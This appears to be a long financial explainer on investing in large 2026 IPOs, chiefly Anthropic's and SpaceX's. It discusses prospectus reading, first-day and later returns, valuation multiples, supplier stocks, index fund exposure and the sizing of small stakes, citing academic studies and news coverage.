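### Does reading help if every fund manager has read it too?

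If thousands of professionals have studied a prospectus, the share price should already reflect most of what is in it. An ordinary investor who notices that Musk controls SpaceX has not discovered anything those professionals missed.

Research shows that the text of a prospectus contains useful information. In a 2010 study, Kathleen Hanley and Gerard Hoberg compared the wording of IPO prospectuses with that of other recent offerings and earlier ones in the same industry. They treated the content that this comparison could not explain as informative and the rest as standard. Companies with more informative prospectuses had offer prices closer to the eventual market price, and so smaller first-day gains, while more standard text went with larger gains. They attribute this to careful research before the offering, which leaves the banks with less to learn from investors.

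In a 2013 study of almost 1,900 US listings from 1997 to 2010, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald found that companies that used more words expressing uncertainty, such as "may" and "approximately", had larger first-day gains and more volatile shares afterwards. This fits the idea that investors demand a discount when a company is hard to value.

Neither study shows that reading the prospectus helps investors who buy after trading begins and so miss the first-day gain. The more useful finding for them is that vague language in a prospectus is a sign of a volatile share.

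Some evidence suggests that investors overlook information in long documents. Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen found that companies that substantially changed the wording of their regular reports tended to have lower returns in the following months, apparently because investors were slow to notice the changes. Investors are less likely to miss something in SpaceX's or Anthropic's filings, which attracted enormous attention. But prices can be wrong even when everyone has read the same facts. In June, pessimists who had read SpaceX's prospectus could do little to bring the price down because so few shares were available to borrow and sell short.

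Marquez is probably right that many individuals don't read prospectuses. Loughran and McDonald found in a later study that investors requested the average company's annual report from the SEC's website only about 28 times around the day it came out. Reading one may not be enough, either. In an experiment with Harvard employees, John Beshears and colleagues found that short, simple prospectuses for investment funds saved people time but hardly changed their choices, and many participants still picked funds with fees too high to make sense for a short investment. But Alastair Lawrence found that individuals earned better returns on companies with clearer and shorter reports, which suggests that some people benefit from information they can understand.

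An investor can also use a prospectus to rule out a share without claiming that its price is wrong. Finding a bargain requires knowing something other investors have missed or judging the same information better, but avoiding a risk requires only recognizing it and deciding not to take it. Barnett's client had set governance criteria in advance, and SpaceX's share structure failed them at any price. A fund manager could read the same pages, decide that the possible gains made up for Musk's control, and buy. Both decisions could be reasonable, because the two investors may have different goals and different amounts to lose.

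Reading the latest version of the prospectus is important. Anthropic's first public filing, on October 26, had full results only up to June. An amendment a week later added the third quarter, when the company went from an operating profit back to a loss.

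## How did the advice fare when Anthropic listed?

Staying away from Anthropic's shares on the first day looked wise for a week, but after two weeks it looked costly. Investors who waited could buy below the first close the next day, and below the offer price by November 24. But the shares then rose, and by December 3 even people who had bought at the opening trade were in profit. A few weeks of trading cannot test advice about three-year returns. The average IPO in Ritter's data trailed the market by about 5.4% a year, or roughly 0.2% in two weeks, and Anthropic's shares can move by far more than that in a few minutes.

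### Pricing and the first day

Anthropic set its price in the usual way, by publishing a range of $70 to $78 a share, taking orders, and then settling on $83 on November 18, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). It set aside up to 20% of the shares for retail investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026). That is up to 196 million shares, worth about $16 billion, close to the amount that individuals got from SpaceX. Even so, most self-directed clients at the fund company Vanguard did not take part in the IPO (Almazora, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, 2026).

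Companies that price their shares above the proposed range have risen an average of 50% on their first day, by Ritter's count. Anthropic's shares seemed headed for a similar gain when they opened on November 19 at $111.50, 34% above the offer price. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) noted that unofficial trading before the listing had pointed to a 27% gain. The shares reached about $115, eased to $107 by midday and closed at $97.17.

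That close was 17% above the offer price and 13% below the opening price. *Anthropic’s $83 IPO* (Singh, 2026) compares two investors with 100 shares each. The first received an allotment for $8,300, and the second paid $11,150 at the open. Both holdings were worth $9,717 at the close, so the first investor had gained $1,417 and the second had lost $1,433. SpaceX's first-day return was similar, but even investors who bought at the open made money.

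### Why $81.3 billion is the record

News reports called Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO the largest ever, yet they also put SpaceX's at $85.7 billion. SpaceX's figure includes the extra shares that its underwriters had an option to buy, while Anthropic's does not. Anthropic's banks had a similar option on up to 147 million shares and used it a day after the debut, according to *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's IPO is larger if both totals include the extra shares or both exclude them.

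| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Main offering | $81.3 billion | $75.0 billion |
| With the underwriters' extra shares | $93.5 billion | $85.7 billion |

Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares at the offer price in a private placement, to buyers including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some headlines include this sale in their larger totals of $107.3 billion before the extra shares and $119.5 billion after. The sale was not open to the public, so it does not belong in a comparison of IPOs. SpaceX still holds the record for a company's value at the offer price.

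### Did waiting pay?

The table shows what each buyer had gained or lost on four dates. The prices come from Singh, Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026), MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026), and *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%* from the Chinese technology site TMTPost.

| Purchase | Nov. 19 close ($97.17) | Nov. 24 close ($81.91) | Dec. 3 close ($121.04) | Dec. 4, 9:47 a.m. ($114.44) |
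|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83.00 | +17% | −1% | +46% | +38% |
| Opening trade, $111.50 | −13% | −27% | +9% | +3% |
| First close, $97.17 | – | −16% | +25% | +18% |
| Second day's close, $88.91 | – | −8% | +36% | +29% |

All of these buyers had beaten the market by December 3. The S&P 500 rose roughly 6% between November 20 and that day, judging by index levels from Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) and the stock site 24/7 Wall St. Its gain since Anthropic's first close was smaller, because it fell on November 20. Someone who bought at the first close was therefore almost 20 percentage points ahead of the market, while someone who bought at the open was only slightly ahead and was about level with it the next morning.

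Waiting one day saved money, and waiting three trading days after the debut saved more. But the shares closed below $83 on only two days, November 24 and 25, and nothing at the time showed that those were the days to buy. On November 23, Moadel (2026) asked in the headline of *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles* whether the shares were headed for $75 or even $50. They fell as low as $75.61 the next day but never got near $50, so an investor holding out for a lower price would have missed the low.

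SpaceX's shares did the reverse, rising to 25% above their first close after three days of trading and then losing almost half their value in seven weeks. The short wait that helped with Anthropic would have hurt with SpaceX, so these two listings don't support waiting any particular number of days. Marquez recommended waiting months. A wait of six months to a year is more defensible, and would mean buying Anthropic between May and November 2027.

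The fall in the first week is also poor evidence that new shares are overpriced, because other AI shares were falling too. Singh points out that the S&P 500 fell more than 10% from its peak on October 6 to November 20. That day Anthropic lost 8.5%, while Nvidia lost about 14% and AMD about 13%.

Purchases by index funds may explain part of the recovery. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reports that MSCI planned to add Anthropic to its main global indexes at the close on November 30, and that the analytics firm Intropic estimated passive funds could buy up to 30% of the shares on offer. Anthropic will also join the Nasdaq-100 on December 21. SpaceX's shares dropped soon after they entered that index, once the funds had bought, so some of Anthropic's gain could be temporary. Investors may equally have decided that the November prices were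 too low.

### Above or below 40 times sales?

Anthropic easily meets Witheiler's test of real sales. It is harder to say how expensive the stock was relative to those sales, because that depends on which shares and which revenue an investor counts.

The basic share count includes only existing shares. The fully diluted count adds shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. At $91.24 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion by the basic count and about $1.7 trillion fully diluted, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). These and other published values imply about 13 billion basic shares and 18.4 billion diluted ones. The diluted count is 41% higher than the basic count, compared with about 10% at SpaceX.

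Trailing revenue also requires an estimate. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. It earned $4.6 billion in 2025, including $1.4 billion in the third quarter, so fourth-quarter revenue was probably between $1.4 billion and $3.2 billion. That puts revenue for the past 12 months at about $35.5 billion, give or take $1 billion, compared with a run rate of $68 billion.

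| Price-to-sales ratio | Trailing revenue, basic shares | Trailing revenue, diluted shares | Run rate, basic shares | Run rate, diluted shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price, $83.00 | 31 | 43 | 16 | 22 |
| First close, $97.17 | 36 | 50 | 19 | 26 |
| December 3, $121.04 | 44 | 63 | 23 | 33 |

Ritter warned about IPOs valued at more than 40 times trailing sales. At the offer price, Anthropic was below that threshold using the basic share count and above it using the diluted count. Reuters reported a ratio of about 40 on November 20, when the ratio was about 34 using the basic count and about 47 using the diluted count.

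Ritter's ratios generally use the basic share count, so the fairest comparison with his data puts Anthropic at about 31 times sales, well below the companies he warned about. But few companies have so many shares yet to be issued. The diluted count better reflects what a buyer pays, because the holders of those shares will also get part of the profits. It slightly overstates the price, since employees usually pay something to exercise their options.

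The threshold of 40 times sales can be given too much weight, since nothing special happens to a business at that multiple. Anthropic is also above Ritter's lower threshold of ten times sales in every column of the table.

A trailing ratio also goes out of date quickly for a company growing this fast. If Anthropic's fourth-quarter revenue only matches its third-quarter revenue, its trailing revenue will reach $50 billion by the end of December, and the diluted ratio at the offer price will fall from 43 to about 30.

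The rise in the share price means that buyers now need faster revenue growth to earn the same return. At the $1.5 trillion offer valuation, revenue had to grow about 28% a year for buyers to earn 10% a year over ten years, assuming a 20% profit margin. The diluted value on December 3 was about $2.2 trillion, so the required growth is now about 33% a year.

### What did analysts find in the prospectus?

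Moadel named two disclosures as risks: a governance structure that leaves the founders in control, and restrictions on share sales that will expire over time. If all basic shares could trade, there would be almost 12 times as many as the banks sold in the IPO, compared with about 20 times at SpaceX.

Both are good reasons for caution, but they don't explain the price well. Anthropic had disclosed its governance weeks before the listing, and the shares fell to $82 and then rose 48% in six trading days while the prospectus stayed the same. Moadel was trying to explain why Anthropic fell on November 23 when the S&P 500 rose about 4%. The simpler explanation in the same article is that Nvidia's decision to bring back Jensen Huang as chief executive mainly helped companies that sell computing power, such as CoreWeave and Oracle, whereas Anthropic rents it.

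Dina pointed to another filing, which showed that Dario Amodei and Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, each sold more than $280 million of stock in the offering. Together, the sales made up only about 0.7% of the main offering, and founders with nearly all their wealth in one company have good reason to sell some of their stock, though some investors take such sales as a bad sign.

The number of shares Anthropic could still issue may be the most useful fact in the prospectus for an outside investor, because counting them changes the price-to-sales ratio more than any point analysts argued about in the first week. Anthropic's spending commitments also matter, as a measure of how much it has to grow.

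### Bulls and skeptics

Three brokers, Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush, started coverage with positive views just as the shares fell below the offer price. Canaccord's target was $135 (Moadel, 2026, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*), and the highest of the three was $150. At $150, Anthropic would be worth about $2.8 trillion fully diluted, or 41 times its run rate. US rules generally make underwriters wait at least ten days after an IPO before publishing research on it, so these brokers probably did not underwrite the offering. ARK Invest, a fund manager known for bets on fast-growing technology companies, bought $90.8 million of the shares around the debut.

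Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at PitchBook, told Reuters that at this valuation "the growth plan is largely priced in", so Anthropic could meet its goals and still give shareholders an ordinary return. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management thought Anthropic, like most IPOs, was probably overpriced when it listed, and saw the drop below $83 as "the real price discovery". The shares have since risen well above that level, though this doesn't prove Andersen wrong about their long-term value.

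Tejal Patel of the SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, was more worried about how volatile the shares might be. Fiona Cincotta, an analyst at the broker StoneX, warned that a slowdown in data center construction could hold back Anthropic's development.

The research firm New Constructs was by far the most pessimistic, suggesting in October that Anthropic might be worth as little as $144 billion, or about $8 a share. The highest broker target is about 19 times that. The gap comes from different assumptions about profits many years from now, so no quarterly report will close it soon.

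### How the listing differed from SpaceX's

| | SpaceX | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing | Fixed at $135 before the roadshow | Range of $70 to $78, then $83 |
| Shares sold, as a percentage of basic shares | 5% | 9% |
| Price-to-sales ratio at the offer price (trailing revenue, basic shares) | 95 | 31 |
| Opening trade compared with the offer price | +11% | +34% |
| First-day return | +19% | +17% |
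| First fall below the offer price | After about a month | On the fourth trading day |

SpaceX was much more expensive relative to its sales than Anthropic and had a smaller float, so both the research on valuation and Miller's argument about scarcity gave more reason to expect its shares to fall. Anthropic was also growing much faster. So far the share prices fit this. At the close on December 3, SpaceX was 14% below its first close and Anthropic was 25% above its own.

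But that comparison is unfair to SpaceX, which had traded for almost six months and had already been through several lock-up releases. After its own first three days of trading, SpaceX had looked like the better purchase. Anthropic also listed in a falling market, which may have made its early prices unusually low. Stan reported that the main US indexes hit seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut. SpaceX, by contrast, listed almost four months before the October peak.

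Insider selling is a risk at both SpaceX and Anthropic. Musk has to wait a year before selling his shares, while Anthropic's founders could sell some of theirs at the offer price.

### OpenAI's plans for 2027

OpenAI is likely to be the next test of the advice. In November, Stan reported that OpenAI planned to go public in 2027, and Reuters reported that it had indicated it might. On December 4, The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) still described it as preparing for a possible listing in 2027. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the week of Anthropic's debut that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply.

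OpenAI's latest sales figures make a listing harder to price. Its run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target for the fourth quarter, according to media reports cited by Xinhua. The news also hurt the shares of other AI companies. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, swung from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day in Tokyo, according to the Associated Press's *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

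The $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking from private investors was 25 times its run rate, while Anthropic's on December 3, based on its diluted share count, was 33 times. But each dollar of Anthropic's run rate is worth more, because that run rate rose by almost half in a quarter while OpenAI's has stopped growing. The two companies also account for partner sales differently, which affects the comparison.

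## Are suppliers, index funds or a small stake better choices?

A broad index fund is the best-supported choice, because its holders own the winners without having to pick them. Suppliers offer more companies to choose from, but many of their shares fell much more than the market in November, when investors began to doubt AI spending. A small stake limits the loss but doesn't make the shares a better buy.

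### Picks and shovels

Bryan Wong's tip takes its name from the gold rushes, when merchants could profit from selling tools whether or not their customers found gold. Today's equivalents sell chips, memory and power equipment, or rent out computing power. An investor who cannot tell which AI developer will win can buy a company that sells to several of them. Many suppliers have also been public for years, so they have long financial records and their lock-ups have expired.

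Gerut writes that this larger field gives investors "a much better shot at owning the next Nvidia", but having more companies to choose from does not by itself improve the odds. Suppose 10 of 100 suppliers and one of three AI developers will triple in value. Someone who picks one company at random has a 10% chance of success among the suppliers and a 33% chance among the developers. The larger field mainly helps an investor who buys many of the suppliers.

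Those suppliers also depend on the same spending. Their sales can fall even while the use of AI grows, because customers buy most equipment to expand. Suppose AI companies have 100 units of computing capacity, then add 50 in one year and 40 in the next. Their capacity grows by 27% in the second year, but their suppliers' sales fall by 20%.

Investors had reason to worry about this in November 2026, when US voters backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict new data centers. The table shows how far some shares had fallen during trading on November 5, two days after the election, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

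| Company or index | Main connection to AI | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chips | 15% |
| Nebius | Rented computing | 15% |
| CoreWeave | Rented computing | 12% |
| Nvidia | Chips | 9% |
| GE Vernova | Power equipment | 6% |
| Nasdaq-100 | – | 5.9% |
| Constellation Energy | Electricity | 3% |
| Amazon | Buys chips and rents out computing | 2.5% |
| Alphabet | Buys chips, rents out computing and develops AI | 2% |

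An index of chip companies had lost 12.25% by the end of the day (International Business Times, *Semiconductor Plunged in Thursday's Market Rout*, 2026), almost three times the S&P 500's 4.4% loss (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). CoreWeave and Nebius had lost at least half their value since October 6. SpaceX fell about 18% between the end of September and November 5, so these two suppliers did much worse than the share they were supposed to replace.

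Investors were reacting to slower expected growth in spending, since nobody was forecasting an immediate drop. According to Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026), the analyst Dan Ives still expected large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027, but thought growth would peak that year instead of in 2028 or 2029. Suppliers fell again on November 20, when Samsung lost 7% and the Dutch equipment maker ASML almost 6%. Dow Jones' *AI Stocks Tumble Across the Globe as Slowdown Fears Mount* (2026) reported that Christopher Wood of the investment bank Jefferies saw no compelling evidence yet that the spending boom had peaked. If Wood is right, some of these shares may have become bargains, but investors who already owned them still saw their value fall.

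Shares in suppliers and developers don't always rise and fall together. Wood thought that if Nvidia stopped backing cloud computing startups, computing could become cheaper for everyone else. That would hurt companies that rent out computing and help Anthropic, which rents a lot of it. Owning both kinds of company therefore offers some protection, though less when investors turn against AI as a whole. The two are also becoming more closely tied. Seven suppliers, including AMD, Broadcom, Micron and the chip manufacturer TSMC, agreed to buy the $26 billion of Anthropic stock in its private placement, according to *Your Index Funds Will Soon Be Forced to Buy This $1.4 Trillion* (Liverance, 2026).

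A good supplier can still be a bad investment if its price already assumes a boom. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, was the best-known supplier of the dot-com years. Its annual sales tripled between 2000 and 2025, but its shares lost almost 90% after their March 2000 peak and didn't close above that peak until December 2025. Nvidia is much cheaper relative to its profit than Cisco was at its peak, when Cisco's price was about 200 times its annual profit. In June 2026, Nvidia's price was 24 times its sales but less than 50 times its profit, because it keeps more than half of its revenue as profit. But that profit depends on customers continuing to buy chips at current prices.

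### Smaller and overlooked listings

Investors could also look for smaller IPOs. *Why the 2026 IPO boom is about to broaden beyond AI mega-deals* (Estrada, Fortune, July 11, 2026) reported that strategists expected more listings from mid-sized companies and neglected industries in the second half of the year, as investors moved money out of a few crowded AI and chip shares. In the first half, 72 companies raised $128 billion in US IPOs. SpaceX accounted for about two-thirds of that, and the number of IPOs was 35% lower than a year earlier.

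The forecast was at best partly right. One huge offering dominated again. Anthropic's IPO raised $93.5 billion, more than twice the roughly $42 billion that the 71 companies other than SpaceX had raised in the first half. When Morningstar (2026) updated its market indexes in September, shares in very small companies and cheaply priced ones had gained a little ground, but the largest companies still made up an unusually large share of the market. The accounting firm EY had made its optimistic IPO forecast conditional on supportive markets, but share prices fell sharply that autumn.

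Even a correct forecast of which companies would list would not have shown whether their shares were worth buying. Ritter's data gives little reason to prefer the smallest newly listed companies, which have trailed the market by far more than large ones.

The best argument for small listings is that they have more room to grow. Jeffrey Stewart, a fund manager, made it in April in *The SpaceX IPO is great — but it won’t deliver 100x returns* (Stewart, 2026). He noted that Amazon was worth about $438 million when it listed, and thought gains of 100 times or more would come from companies worth less than $500 million. Nvidia was also worth less than $1 billion when it listed in 1999. But Stewart's examples are companies that succeeded. By Ritter's figures, large gains were no more common among smaller companies, at least over three years. About 7% of companies with sales below $100 million gained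 more than 200% in that time, compared with about 9% of larger ones.

### Owning SpaceX without choosing to

An index fund buys whatever its index contains, so its holders can become SpaceX shareholders without choosing to. A total-market fund can add a large new listing after five trading days, though S&P 500 funds cannot own SpaceX or Anthropic yet. SpaceX even appeared in a Charles Schwab fund meant to hold cheaply priced shares, according to Morningstar's *The 179 ETFs That Own SpaceX*. This probably happened because the fund's index uses price-to-earnings ratios, and SpaceX's losses made its ratio negative, which the formula treated as cheap.

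The amounts are small because most indexes count only a company's float, the shares available for public trading. SpaceX was worth $2.4 trillion when it joined the main US index run by Morningstar (2026), but only 4.5% of that was float, so it ranked 106th. It made up 0.15% of the index, or $15 of a $10,000 holding. If the index had counted all of SpaceX's shares, that $15 would have been more than $300.

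The next table shows how much of a $10,000 investment goes into each company. The SpaceX figures use its actual weights on June 30, from Vanguard's *A small step for SpaceX; not a giant leap for indexing* (2026), and on July 10, from Morningstar. Most of the Anthropic figures are pre-listing estimates from Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026).

| Type of index fund | SpaceX | Anthropic (estimate) |
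|---|---|---|
| Total US market | $14 | $5 to $15 |
| Large US growth companies | $29 | $15 to $30 |
| US companies outside the S&P 500 | $119 | $65 to $130 |
| Nasdaq-100 | $121 | $75 to $150 |
| S&P 500 | $0 | $0 |

The range for the Nasdaq-100 comes from two forecasts of how much its funds, which hold about $800 billion, will buy. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) gives the lower forecast. JPMorgan, cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, gives the higher one of more than $12 billion.

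Vanguard's estimates for Anthropic now look low because they were based on a float worth at most $105 billion. At the December 3 price, the shares sold in the IPO were worth about $136 billion, which would be roughly $20 of a $10,000 holding in a total-market fund.

These stakes will grow as lock-ups end. For that reason, McCann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s IPO Means for Your Index Fund*, expects lock-ups to determine the long-term effect. SpaceX's share of the Nasdaq-100 was already due to rise from 1.28% to 2.82% in September, or from $128 to $282 per $10,000, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX set to get weighting boost in Nasdaq 100 after index rebalance* (2026). If index providers counted every share free to trade by the end of October, the $14 in a total-market fund would become roughly $80 at the early December price.

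Parekh compares index fund holders to force-fed geese because their funds have to buy at any price. That describes the rules fairly, but SpaceX makes up only a small part of a total-market fund. If SpaceX had become worthless at the end of June, such a fund would have lost 0.14%, less than it often moves in a day. An investor who objects to SpaceX on principle can look for an index that excludes companies with poor governance, though Choe (2026), in *You can ignore AI giants like SpaceX, but your 401(k) won't*, notes that such indexes take some effort to find.

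Index funds offer much less protection against a general fall in AI shares. Technology companies made up 33.5% of Morningstar's total US market index in April 2026, up from 22.5% five years earlier, and many of them supply AI developers or build data centers. An investor who adds chip makers to an index fund is therefore buying more of what they already own.

Some advisers prefer to wait until these companies join the major indexes. One of them, Maria Castillo Dominguez, argued in The Daily Upside's *How Retirement Savers Can Profit from Big IPOs* that the best long-term returns have come after a share joins an index. Tesla is an exception, since its shares rose more than a hundredfold between their first close in 2010 and December 2020, when it joined the S&P 500. A total-market fund owned Tesla for most of that rise, so the choice of index can matter a lot.

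### What a small stake can do

The ten SpaceX shares that Barnett's client bought fell from about $1,610 at the first close to about $1,320 by December 4, a loss of $290. In a $161,000 portfolio, the shares would have made up 1% of the total at the first close, and the loss would have been about 0.2%.

The table shows how stakes of different sizes would change the value of a $100,000 portfolio if everything else in it kept its price.

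| What happens to the share | 1% stake | 5% stake | 20% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | −$1,000 | −$5,000 | −$20,000 |
| Halves | −$500 | −$2,500 | −$10,000 |
| Doubles | +$1,000 | +$5,000 | +$20,000 |
| Rises tenfold | +$9,000 | +$45,000 | +$180,000 |

Putting 1% of a portfolio into a listing limits the possible loss, but the shares would have to rise enormously to add much to the portfolio. Thomas Rindahl, another adviser quoted by The Daily Upside, supported putting 1% or 2% into these IPOs because they might rise tenfold or a hundredfold. SpaceX's size makes that unlikely, since even a tenfold rise from the offer price would make it worth $17.7 trillion, more than three times as much as Nvidia in the summer of 2026.

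Barnett's comparison with a lottery ticket overstates both the likely loss and the possible gain. A SpaceX shareholder probably won't lose the whole stake, as a lottery player usually does, and no plausible rise in SpaceX would turn $1,610 into a fortune. The purchase makes more sense for an investor who would otherwise give in later and buy far more.

Timing also matters little at this size. If the client had spent the same $1,610 at SpaceX's highest price in June, the shares would have been worth about $940 on December 4. Buying at that peak would have cost another $380, or about 0.2% of a $161,000 portfolio.

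The limit works only if the investor sticks to it. Someone who puts 1% each into SpaceX, Anthropic, OpenAI and three chip makers has 6% in companies that may all fall together. Buying more after each drop also removes the limit on the loss. Gains raise the risk too, because a 1% stake that rises tenfold becomes about 9% of the portfolio, and the owner then has to decide whether to sell some.

### Why winners are costly to miss and hard to pick

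Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, published the best-known evidence on this in 2018. He studied about 25,300 companies whose shares traded in the United States between 1926 and 2016, and calculated how much more their shareholders gained than they would have from Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. The best 4% of companies accounted for the entire net gain of about $35 trillion, and 90 companies produced more than half of it. The other 96% together did no better than Treasury bills.

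An investor who had owned every company except the best 4% would have taken all the risk of the stock market but earned only the return on a very safe loan. This supports the warning by Yves Bonzon of Julius Baer against avoiding IPOs altogether, because every future winner has to list at some point.

But the same numbers show how hard it is to choose the best companies. Someone who picked ten at random had about a 66% chance of owning none of the best 4%, and even with 50 companies the chance was 13%. More than half of the shares earned less than Treasury bills while they were listed. Professional investors do not pick at random, but Choe reports that only 21% of actively managed US stock funds survived the past decade and beat their average index-fund competitor.

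An index fund solves both problems because it holds the winners along with everything else. But its investors earn an ordinary return, so it won't satisfy someone who wants to repeat Nvidia's rise.

Bessembinder measured gains in dollars, which favors companies that are already large. If SpaceX had returned 5 percentage points more than Treasury bills in its first year, measured from the offer price, it would have created about $89 billion of wealth by his method. Someone who bought ten shares at that price would have made about $68 more than they would have in Treasury bills.
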